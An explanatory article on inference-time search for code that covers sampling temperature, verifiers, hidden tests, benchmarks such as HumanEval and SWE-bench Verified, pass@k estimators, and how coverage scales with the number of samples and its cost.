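# Inference-time search for correct code: parallel sampling, iterative feedback, and the gap between pass@1 and pass@k

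## How a model searches for a program, and how the result is tested

Inference-time search for code means having a language model write more than one program for the same task, then submitting one of them. Inference is when people use a finished model, as opposed to training, when its developers build it. Writing the extra programs takes more computing time but doesn't change the model. Search works because a model that gets a task wrong on one attempt often gets it right on another. However, the right program has to be told apart from the wrong ones, usually with tests, and those tests can be wrong. The value of the extra computation depends on how much of the gain remains after these errors.

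Large-scale sampling for code goes back to two systems, OpenAI's Codex and DeepMind's AlphaCode. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) presented Codex, a model trained on public code. With one program per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 small Python problems. With 100 programs per problem, it solved 70.2%, counting a problem as solved if any of the programs passed the tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) presented AlphaCode, which was built for programming contests. It drew up to millions of programs for a single problem and submitted at most ten. In ten simulated contests on the Codeforces website, it ranked on average within the top 54.3% of participants, roughly the middle of the field. Newer models have since surpassed both systems, and the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and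 Applications* (2025) puts the best scores on Codex's problem set above 95%.

### Why two attempts differ

A language model writes a program one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and repeats the process. AlphaCode wrote its programs this way until it drew a token that marks the end of the code. The program was then ready to compile and run. Because each token affects the probabilities of later ones, one different token near the start can lead to a quite different program.

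Temperature, written T, controls how far the draws spread. The software divides each score z by T before converting it:

`p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z(j)/T)`

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.2, the first token's probability rises to 99.3% and the third's falls almost to zero. At T = 0, the software always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding, so a second attempt would repeat the first. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) used temperature 0 in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* when they wanted a single most likely output, and 0.5 when they wanted 80 different programs per task.

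The best temperature depends on how many programs the model samples. For a mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for a single program and 0.8 for a hundred. A low temperature keeps the model close to its most probable answer, which suits a single attempt. With a hundred attempts, more variety helps because only one has to be right. Li and colleagues found a weaker effect, with solve rates changing little over a wide range of temperatures. They also increased variety by asking for half the programs in Python and half in C++, and by putting random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt.

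The chance that a single attempt passes varies enormously from task to task. Chen and colleagues give three examples for Codex: 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers at even positions, and 0.005, or one in two hundred, for undoing a simple scrambling of a string. A user who tries that last task once will almost certainly conclude that the model cannot do it.

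### One task, three candidates

Another task from the same set asks for a function, `get_positive`, that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The prompt contains the function's name, a one-sentence description and two worked examples, which *CodeCoT* (2023) reproduces. A candidate is one complete program for the task. The last lines of three possible candidates are shown below, where `l` is the input list.

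```python
return [x for x in l if x > 0]        # candidate A
return [x for x in l if x >= 0]       # candidate B
return [int(x) for x in l if x > 0]   # candidate C
```

The first two rows of the table are the examples from the prompt. The third is an extra test with decimals in it.

| Input | Correct output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [-1, 2, -4, 5, 6] | [2, 5, 6] | pass | pass | pass |
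| [5, 3, -5, 2, -3, 3, 9, 0, 123, 1, -10] | [5, 3, 2, 3, 9, 123, 1] | pass | fail (keeps the 0) | pass |
| [0.5, -1, 2.7] | [0.5, 2.7] | pass | pass | fail (gives [0, 2]) |

Candidate A is correct. Candidate B is wrong about zero, which the second example happens to catch. Candidate C converts every number to an integer by cutting off the fraction, so 2.7 becomes 2 and 0.5 becomes 0, which is not positive. Real models make mistakes like C's. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) read ten programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests but failed stricter ones, and one made exactly this error on the same task. The ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. A test with decimals can also miss the error if the decimals have whole values, as in [2.0, -1], because Python treats 2.0 and 2 as equal.

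A false positive is a wrong candidate that passes the tests. C is a false positive when the tests are the two examples in the prompt, but B is not.

### Three forms of search

The simplest form is repeated sampling. The software sends the same prompt to the model k times, and the attempts are independent, so they can all run at once. For `get_positive`, it might collect twenty candidates, run each on the two examples, discard those that fail as B does, and submit one of the rest, which could be A or C. An attempt is much longer for an agent, a model that works through software tools. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model repair real software in this way and counted each entire run, including every exchange between the model and its tools, as one attempt.

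Sequential revision puts the last candidate back into the prompt together with what went wrong. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability separately. The model gets the problem, its own faulty program, and either the error message or a test that the program failed, and has to write a corrected version. For candidate B, the feedback would be the second example and a stray zero, and the repair is to delete one character. *CodeCoT* gives an example with the same function. The model's first version closed the description's quotation marks too early, so Python tried to parse the worked examples as code and stopped with a syntax error. After receiving the error message, the model put the marks in the right place. Candidate C passes both examples in the prompt, so they would provide no feedback for revising it.

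In tree search, the software keeps several partial or complete candidates and chooses at each step which to extend, revise or abandon. The first branches might be plans, such as looping through the list or filtering it in one line, and the later ones different pieces of code for each plan. This requires a way to score unfinished work, but half a program usually won't run. Li and colleagues point out that changing one character, which is the only difference between A and B, can completely alter a program's behaviour, and that it is hard to judge whether a partial or incorrect program is useful.

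### Producing a correct program and recognising it

All these procedures must both generate a correct candidate and identify it. Brown and colleagues define coverage as the share of tasks on which at least one candidate is correct, and treat the ability to identify correct candidates as a second quantity. With unlimited draws, a model that gives every possible sequence of tokens a probability above zero would reach 100% coverage, but it would also write every wrong program. Coverage is therefore informative only at a practical number of draws, and it helps a user only if something then identifies the correct program.

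Chen and colleagues measured both steps, using a version of Codex further trained on standalone functions. Its pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, was 37.7%. Its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct, was 77.5%. They then chose one of the 100 programs for each task without running any tests, taking the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. The chosen program was correct on 44.5% of tasks, a measure called submitted accuracy. This selection method therefore gained about 7 percentage points over a single attempt, out of the roughly 40 that a perfect choice among the 100 programs would have gained.

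A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, such as a set of tests, a second model acting as judge, or a proof checker. An oracle is a verifier that makes no mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues give the proof checker as an example, since any formal proof it accepts is correct. Tests and judge models do accept some incorrect programs (false positives). Wrongly rejecting a correct program does less harm to repeated sampling, because the software can draw again and may get another correct program that passes. Drawing again doesn't help if the verifier rejects every correct program for a task, but Stroebl and colleagues thought it unclear whether this ever happens in practice.

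### Public tests, hidden tests and the benchmarks

The search may run public tests, but evaluators reserve hidden tests for scoring the result. This arrangement comes from programming contests, where the problem statement includes an example or two and a server checks each submission on a much larger set that competitors never see. Li and colleagues apply the same rule to their system, which may use only the information a human competitor would have when choosing its ten submissions. If an experiment uses the hidden tests to choose among candidates, it measures pass@k, an upper bound on the score the system could have achieved by itself.

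The same tests can be used during the search or to score its result. Stroebl and colleagues used a benchmark's ordinary tests during the search and a stricter version to score the result. If they had used the ordinary tests for both, candidate C would have counted as a success and nobody would have noticed a gap.

**HumanEval** is the set of 164 hand-written Python functions that Chen and colleagues published with Codex. Its prompts generally contain worked examples, which the search may use, but the score comes from a separate suite averaging 7.7 tests per task by their count. **HumanEval+** keeps the tasks and raises the average to 764.1 tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced it in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). They had ChatGPT propose awkward inputs, altered these automatically to make many more, and compared each candidate's output with that of a reference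 solution. They caught one program that had passed all the original tests but did not reliably return the common elements of two lists in sorted order, because it sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order.

**MBPP**, which Austin and colleagues released the same year as HumanEval, has 974 short Python tasks for beginners, with three tests each. The prompt shows all three tests, and the same three are used for scoring. This is a minor flaw when a model answers only once, and Austin and colleagues found that solutions mostly held up on tests outside the prompt. The flaw is serious for search, because a method that selects or revises programs by running the tests in the prompt is using the tests that determine its score. *PaT* (2026) warns of this leak in comparisons between search methods. **MBPP+** has about 35 times as many tests as MBPP, according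 to *DolphCoder* (2024), so most of its tests are not in the prompt.

**CodeContests** was released with AlphaCode. Its test set has 165 Codeforces problems, each with one or two public examples and about two hundred tests for scoring. Li and colleagues generated most of the scoring tests after checking accepted programs by hand and finding that 62% were false positives under the raw data. Adding tests and removing poorly tested problems reduced this to 4%. **LiveCodeBench** collects contest problems from three websites and records their dates, so evaluators can restrict a comparison to problems published after a model's training data ends. The 2024 version had 511 problems. The examples in each problem statement are public, but programs are scored on unseen tests, about 17 per problem.

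**SWE-bench Verified** tests repairs to real software instead of small functions. The original benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023), drew 2,294 reported issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these issues for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and 500 went into the new set. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and its candidate is a patch (a set of edits). Some of the scoring tests fail before the repair and must pass after it; the others passed before and must still pass. The agent sees neither group, though it can run the project's existing tests or write its own. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which documents that research group's own runs, describes a simple loop in which the agent takes one action, sees the output, then takes the next action. Epoch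 AI also deletes the later part of the project's history, where an agent could otherwise look up the human repair. The SWE-bench maintainers' leaderboard also lists systems that make several attempts and review them, so a score there may already include search.

The hidden tests of this benchmark are themselves unreliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, and because the issue never mentions that name, many valid repairs fail immediately. This is close to the case Stroebl and colleagues had left open, in which drawing more samples does not help. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions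 from memory. It stopped reporting scores and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Later that year it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because the tests reject correct code and some because they accept incomplete repairs. Researchers who call a benchmark's hidden tests an oracle are assuming that neither kind of error occurs.

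## What pass@1 and pass@k measure

With the model, settings and scoring procedure (usually a benchmark's hidden tests) fixed, each task has some probability p that a single attempt passes. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, point out that p depends on the whole evaluation, so a different scorer or a tighter resource limit changes p. For example, the hidden tests that import `get_annotation` fail many valid repairs, so p is low on that task even for a model that can solve the problem.

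Three standard measures average some function of p over the tasks in a benchmark:

- `pass@1 = average of p`
- `pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k`
- `pass^k = average of p^k`

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that k independent attempts all fail, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one passes. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k pass. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly every time. At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal pass@1.

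Their values diverge quickly as k grows. The table gives their values for a tiny benchmark made up of the three Codex tasks whose success rates Chen and colleagues published.

| Task | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number | 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| Sum the odd numbers at even positions | 17% | 42.8% | 0.5% |
| Undo a simple scrambling | 0.5% | 1.5% | about 0% |
| Average | 35.8% | 48.1% | 24.5% |

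Submitted accuracy is the share of tasks on which the one submitted program is correct. It can't be computed from p alone, because it also depends on how the system chooses among candidates. Picking one of k independent candidates at random gives pass@1. Always picking a correct candidate when there is one gives pass@k, which is why Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests. Real selection methods usually score between the two, but Chen and colleagues found that choosing the program with the highest total log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random. Pass@k is an upper limit only when the candidates are independent, because a system that revises its programs from feedback may reach a correct one that k fresh attempts would have missed.

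### Estimating pass@k

Because p is unknown, evaluators run n attempts on each task and count the number c that pass. The fraction c/n is an unbiased estimate of p, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated experiments. For pass@k, the obvious method is to draw exactly k attempts and check whether any passed, but this is noisy because each task contributes a single yes or no. Chen and colleagues list this method among the unbiased ones, although *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls it biased.

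Their own method gets more out of the same attempts. They drew 200 programs per task and used this estimate for each:

`estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k attempts that can be chosen from n. Since n − c attempts failed, C(n − c, k) of these groups contain only failures, and this number is zero if fewer than k attempts failed. The estimate is therefore the share of these groups that include at least one success.

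To see why it is unbiased, choose any k of the n attempts before running them. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^k. This is true of every group of k, so the expected share of groups that contain only failures is also (1 − p)^k. It doesn't matter that the groups overlap, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing with algebra. The count c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share is

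`sum over c of [C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c)`

The three counting terms reduce to C(n − k, c). Factoring (1 − p)^k out of the sum leaves the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, which add up to 1.

Suppose 3 of 10 attempts pass and k = 3. There are 120 possible groups of three attempts, and 35 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 35/120 = 0.708. The shortcut of putting c/n straight into the formula for pass@k gives 1 − 0.7^3 = 0.657. This is too low because it amounts to drawing three attempts from the ten with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn more than once.

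The exact value of pass@3 is 0.657 when p = 0.3, but three passes in ten attempts do not establish that p is 0.3. If p really is 0.3 and an evaluator repeats the ten attempts many times, c will vary. The estimates from groups will average 0.657, the correct value, while those from the shortcut will average 0.614. The shortcut's average is too low because the curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards, so underestimating p raises the estimated failure rate more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it. Chen and colleagues found that this shortfall doesn't fully disappear even when n is more than five times k. Because the shortfall shrinks as n grows, a model can appear to improve merely because someone sampled it more often.

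The matching estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is 1/120, or about 0.8%, in the example. The shortcut gives 0.3^3 = 2.7%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that the shortcut is biased upwards.

Neither estimate works when k is greater than n. Singh and Singh proved that n attempts per task generally do not determine pass@k in that case, even with unlimited tasks. They used Brown and colleagues' published data to bound the failure rate at k = 1,000 from 16 attempts per task. The highest and lowest rates consistent with the data differed by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600, depending on the model and benchmark. Any forecast within that range depends on an assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks.

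Extra attempts also cannot replace extra tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating the 400 outcomes as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for pass@1, but the correct figure for generalising to new tasks was 7.3 points because the sample contained only 20 tasks.

### The gap between one attempt and three

For a single task, the gain from having three attempts instead of one is

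`pass@3 − pass@1 = 1 − (1 − p)^3 − p = p(1 − p)(2 − p)`

The gain is zero at p = 0, where no attempt works, and at p = 1, where the first attempt always works. For three attempts, it peaks at p = 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.42, where the chance of success rises from 42% to about 81%, a gain of about 38 points. With more attempts, the peak moves towards harder tasks. For ten attempts, it is near p = 0.23, with a gain of about 70 points.

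A benchmark's gap is the average of these gains, so it depends on how p is spread across the tasks as well as on its average. Suppose one model has p = 0.3 on every task. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@3 is 65.7%. A second model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is also 30%, but its pass@3 and pass@1000 are 30% too. These are the two extremes for a pass@1 of 30%, and real benchmarks fall between them. Pass^3 ranks the two models in the opposite order, with 2.7% for the first and 30% for the second.

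A published pass@1 is therefore not enough to calculate pass@3. For the three Codex tasks above, the formula would turn the average of 35.8% into 73.6% instead of the true 48.1%. Results from *τ-bench* show how much real tasks can vary in difficulty. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2%.

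A wide gap means that many tasks have middling values of p. The model can solve them but not consistently, so a search can find correct solutions that a single attempt might miss. A narrow gap is harder to interpret. It may mean that the model solves each task either always or never. For example, *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports that pass^3 equals pass@3 for GPT-6-astra on one group of analytical tasks, which can only happen if, on each task, the agent is right on all three attempts or wrong on all three. But a narrow gap at k = 3 can also hide tasks with a small p. Codex's unscrambling task gains one point from three attempts and 39 points from a hundred.

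A high pass@1 also narrows the gap, since a model that scores 90% cannot gain more than 10 points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that a stronger coding agent gained 12.7 points from five attempts, while a weaker one gained 18.5. They attribute the smaller gain to the stronger agent's more consistent solutions. But each agent gained about 35% of what it would have gained if all tasks had been equally hard for it, so the difference may come mostly from the stronger agent's higher starting point.

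Training can also change pass@1 and pass@k separately. Milletarì and Kundu tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated business tasks before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that pass a check. Pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 points in all five business areas, but pass@20 hardly changed. The model had mostly become more dependable on tasks it could already solve. In other cases pass@k falls while pass@1 rises, because the model stops trying unlikely approaches that occasionally work. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole pass@k curve, from k = 1 to k = 256.

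### What counts as one attempt

Suppose a system writes a program, runs the hidden tests, and starts over up to twice if the program fails. It submits one program per task, so its developers report the result as pass@1. If each attempt passes with probability p = 0.3 on every task, they would report 65.7% for a model whose pass@1 is 30%. The 65.7% is pass@3, because the system used the hidden tests to choose which program to submit.

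A cruder mistake is to treat tests as attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes an implementation of pass@5 that scored a single program by entering the number of tests as n and the number passed as c. A program that passes four tests out of ten is wrong, but this calculation gives it a score of 0.976 out of 1. In the paper's synthetic experiment, the error inflated scores by 0.92 on average.

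The pass@1 label is more defensible when a system generates many candidates internally and chooses one without the hidden tests. If it writes twenty programs, runs its own tests and submits one, the result is the submitted accuracy of the search. It is also fair to call this the pass@1 of the whole system, since a user who runs the system once gets that success rate. It is not the pass@1 of the model, and comparing it with another model's single attempt would credit the model with gains from the search. Measuring the system's pass@3 would require running the entire search three times.

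The boundary is even less clear for agents, because one attempt can include many rounds of running code and fixing it. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes PASS@(k,T), where k is the number of independent attempts and T is the number of rounds of interaction allowed in each. Two agents may have the same pass@1 even though one was allowed many more rounds than the other.

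Another difficult case is a tool that shows the user k programs to check by hand. Pass@k is the chance that at least one is correct, but the user has to verify them. With p = 0.3 and three programs, a user who stops at the first correct one reads 2.2 programs on average, and 34% of the time all three are wrong. These figures assume that the user never accepts a wrong program, but someone who checked `get_positive` only against its two worked examples might accept candidate C. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses pass@1 as its main measure because developers tend to inspect only one solution.

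At very large k, guessing can be enough, since any p above zero eventually brings pass@k close to 100%. A different paper also titled *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. An ordinary model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts per problem, but picking among the 30 values at random would succeed 97% of the time within a hundred tries. Guessing is less likely to work for code, since random text almost never passes a large test suite. It can still work when a task has a yes-or-no answer and few tests. A program that answers at random passes three such tests one time in eight, and at least one of twenty such programs would pass 93% of the time.

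### Criticisms and proposed replacements

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k ranks models unreliably when there are few attempts. They propose a Bayesian estimate of p, which updates a prior belief with the results. If every value of p is equally likely at the start, c passes in n attempts give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). Ten failures in ten attempts then give 8.3% instead of zero, with a range of uncertainty. They ran models 80 times on four sets of competition mathematics problems and counted how many runs each method needed before its ranking settled. On one set, the Bayesian estimate needed 27 runs on average, while the best version of pass@k needed about 49. On another, neither ranking settled reliably within 80 runs.

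This comparison is less damaging to pass@k than it looks, because Hariri and colleagues took the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 runs as the correct one, and average accuracy is pass@1. They also prove that their estimate, with that prior, always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. So the experiment shows that pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 are slow ways to find the model with the best pass@1. A model with a lower pass@1 can have a higher pass@8, and a ranking by pass@8 ought to reflect that. Hariri and colleagues' complaint that pass@k had no exact variance formula was more serious, but Milletarì and Kundu have since derived one. Bayesian methods can estimate pass@k too, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains, although a benchmark-wide figure needs a model of how p varies between tasks.

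Other critics want a measure of reliability. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which p is at least a threshold τ. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1 all thresholds count equally. At k = 3 about half the weight is on thresholds below 0.2, and at k = 100 more than 99% is on thresholds below 0.05, so pass@100 provides almost no information about reliability. In one of their experiments, on integration problems, models trained with two different methods had similar pass@1 scores of 59.7% and 57.9%. The first model solved 66% of tasks at least a fifth of the time, compared with 60% for the second, but the second solved 56% of tasks at least four-fifths of the time, compared with 49% for the first.

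*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes G-Pass@k, which requires at least a chosen share of the k attempts to pass. Pass@k, which requires one success, and pass^k, which requires all k, are its two extremes. If three of ten attempts pass, the estimated chance for k = 3 is 70.8% for at least one success, 18.3% for at least two, and 0.8% for all three.

Pass@k also doesn't measure how similar the programs are. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in a third paper titled *Beyond Pass@k*, measured similarity with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that isn't fooled by renamed variables or changed formatting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness raised pass@1 by 9.5 points and pass@10 by 11.5 on average, but it made the programs more alike in 57% of 2,745 before-and-after comparisons. Adding a reward for avoiding near-duplicates increased the average gains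 to 16.4 points in pass@1 and 19.7 in pass@10. They still judged their models by pass@k, and used similarity to explain the scores and guide training rather than to replace the metric.

One argument for keeping pass@k is that it shows what training can reach. According to *The Flexibility Trap* (2026), reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct solutions that the model sometimes produces. Milletarì and Kundu disagree, saying that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds performance after training. Their caution seems right, since what a model learns on one task can raise p on another.

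The argument from search is stronger, because pass@k helps show where a search falls short. If pass@k is high but submitted accuracy is low, the selection method needs work. If both are low, better selection will not help much. *What Broke & Why* recommends using pass@1 for claims about what a deployed system delivers and pass@k for claims about what a model can produce, and never switching between them without saying so. Milletarì and Kundu would report pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together, with their uncertainties. A report on a search system must also include submitted accuracy, because none of those three measures depends on which program the system submits.

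## How success grows with the number of independent samples

The results of AlphaCode, a system built for programming contests, kept improving up to a million samples per problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) measured the same effect in ordinary language models, and several later papers reanalyse its published samples. The title refers to the theorem that a monkey hitting keys at random will eventually type any given text.

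### The Large Language Monkeys measurements

The experiment covered two coding benchmarks and three sets of mathematics problems. On CodeContests, two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters each wrote 10,000 independent Python programs per problem. The other coding benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 issues from SWE-bench that each need changes to only one file. These issues needed more context than Llama 3 could handle, so Brown and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with Moatless Tools, a scaffold (software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands). They stopped at 250 attempts per issue to limit costs.

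Coverage rose steadily on all five benchmarks. DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one sample and 56% with 250. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000, more than 300 times as many. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems with 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

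"Large Language Monkeys" compares its 56% with the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system of the time. This comparison makes repeated sampling look better than it is, because the 56% is pass@250, which counts a problem as solved if any of 250 samples is correct, whereas a user of the other system would have received correct solutions to 43% of the problems.

For most models and tasks, a simple formula fits the growth:

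`log(coverage) ≈ a × k^b`

Both constants are negative, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100% as attempts increase. The curve through DeepSeek's results at 1 and 250 attempts has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% coverage at five attempts, and Brown and colleagues measured 29.6%. Each doubling of attempts adds about 5 percentage points along the curve, so the second attempt adds about as much as attempts 126 to 250 together.

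The formula is less exact than the scaling laws that relate training compute to model performance. It fits Llama-3-8B-Instruct poorly on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proofs, and there is no curve to fit when coverage stays at zero. It still allows moderate extrapolation. The lead author's later thesis, Brown (2025), *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, used 1,000 samples per problem to forecast coverage at 10,000, with an average error of 2.5 points without the formal proofs and 3.8 points with them.

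Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family have coverage curves of similar shape when k is on a logarithmic scale, with the curves of weaker models shifted to the right. If a weaker model needs ten times as many samples as a stronger one to reach 20% coverage, it will also need roughly ten times as many to reach 40%.

### Why the average rises more slowly than any single task

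On a single task, the failure rate (1 − p)^k shrinks exponentially as k grows, much faster than a power law does. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed both patterns in Pythia's results on 128 mathematics problems. Each problem followed an exponential curve, while the average across problems followed a power law.

The explanation is that p varies between tasks. Suppose a benchmark has tasks spread evenly over every value of p from 0 to 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

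`integral from 0 to 1 of (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)`

so pass@k = k/(k + 1). The table compares this benchmark with one where p = 0.5 on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%.

| Attempts | p = 0.5 on every task | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90.9% |
| 100 | almost exactly 100% | 99.0% |

The easy tasks in the mixed benchmark are solved quickly, so the hard ones determine the rest of the curve. After 99 attempts, tasks with p below 5% account for more than 99% of the remaining failures. The failure probability for each of those tasks still falls exponentially, but very slowly.

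Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this result and, under mild conditions, its converse. If the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(s − 1), then for large k the average failure rate falls in proportion to 1/k^s. The even spread is the case s = 1, where doubling the number of attempts halves the failures. A smaller s means that more tasks have tiny success rates. Halving the failures then takes four times as many attempts at s = 0.5 and sixteen times as many at s = 0.25.

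This also explains some of the exceptions. When Llama 3 8B was the target of repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to make a model produce content it should refuse), the success rate rose faster than any power law. Every prompt in the set worked within the sampling budget, so no group of extremely hard cases slowed the average down. If some tasks have p = 0, coverage instead levels off below 100%.

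The theorem applies when k is large enough for coverage to be near its limit. It doesn't explain why the formula also fits Gemma-2B's curve, which ends at 7.1% coverage, so at low coverage the power law is only an empirical description. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may turn up so often because benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks with a range of difficulty, and because researchers may be more likely to report neat patterns.

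When problems vary in difficulty, the average success rate can greatly overstate the benefit of a few extra samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from Brown and colleagues' mathematics data, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per try. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured success rates for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. It can still solve most of those with enough tries, and Brown and colleagues reached 98.4% coverage with 10,000 samples.

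The same calculation for software repair gives an even larger discrepancy. If DeepSeek's model had a pass@1 of 15.9% on every issue, it would have solved 58% of SWE-bench Lite in five attempts. It actually solved 29.6% in five attempts and slightly less than 58% in 250.

Switching to a second model has limited benefit because different models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the mathematics problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, but would have added 5 if their failures were independent. Coding agents also share failures. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not resolved by any of 175 submitted systems.

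Forecasting coverage by estimating the spread of p worked better than an ordinary curve fit on synthetic data, but not on real data. Schaeffer and colleagues got about a tenth of the curve fit's error on synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent. Iyengar used 32 samples per problem to forecast coverage at up to 8,192 samples on mathematics and CodeContests problems. The forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average with a fitted distribution of difficulty and by 2.6 with a plain power law. Both methods depend on an uncertain assumption about how many of the problems with no successes in 32 samples have a small p and how many have a p of zero.

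### What the samples cost

A cheap model given several attempts can solve more tasks for less money than an expensive model given one. Brown and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite, using the same scaffold for each model and 2024 API prices.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
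| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

DeepSeek's advantage came from its price. One GPT-4o attempt cost as much as 18 DeepSeek attempts but was only about 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The comparison assumes that picking out a correct attempt costs nothing, because the 29.6% is pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts is correct.

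The savings shrink as the number of attempts grows. At the same price per attempt, 250 attempts on every issue would cost $540. Going from 5 attempts to 250 would solve about 79 more issues at roughly $6.70 each, over ten times what GPT-4o cost per solved issue. But these additional issues are harder, and GPT-4o's single attempt may not have solved them either.

Brown and colleagues also compared the two Llama 3 models at equal computation. The 8-billion-parameter model had higher coverage on all three mathematics benchmarks, but the 70-billion-parameter model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests. Which model is better on a hard task depends on the chance of success per unit of computation. Suppose a large model needs nine times as much computation per sample as a small one. If the small model succeeds 1% of the time, 99 samples give it a 63% chance of solving the task. The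 same computation produces 11 samples from the large model. If each succeeds 12% of the time, the large model has a 75% chance of solving the task. If each succeeds only 5% of the time, its chance is 43%, which is lower than the small model's.

Iyengar's 2026 comparison used the same Llama 3 samples but scored the submitted program instead of coverage, and tried several ways of counting a sample against the budget. When both model size and output length counted, one CodeContests sample from the 70-billion-parameter model used as much of the budget as 10.7 from the smaller one. Always using the strongest model was still within about a point of the best possible plan on CodeContests when public tests selected the program. It was the best plan when the amount counted per sample rose only slowly with model size. On the mathematics problems, with a simulated verifier, the same rule lost about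 12 points, mostly because small budgets did not cover even one sample from the large model. The 2024 pattern therefore holds on CodeContests when a real selection step replaces the oracle. Because the samples are the same, the result is little evidence about the prices of current models.

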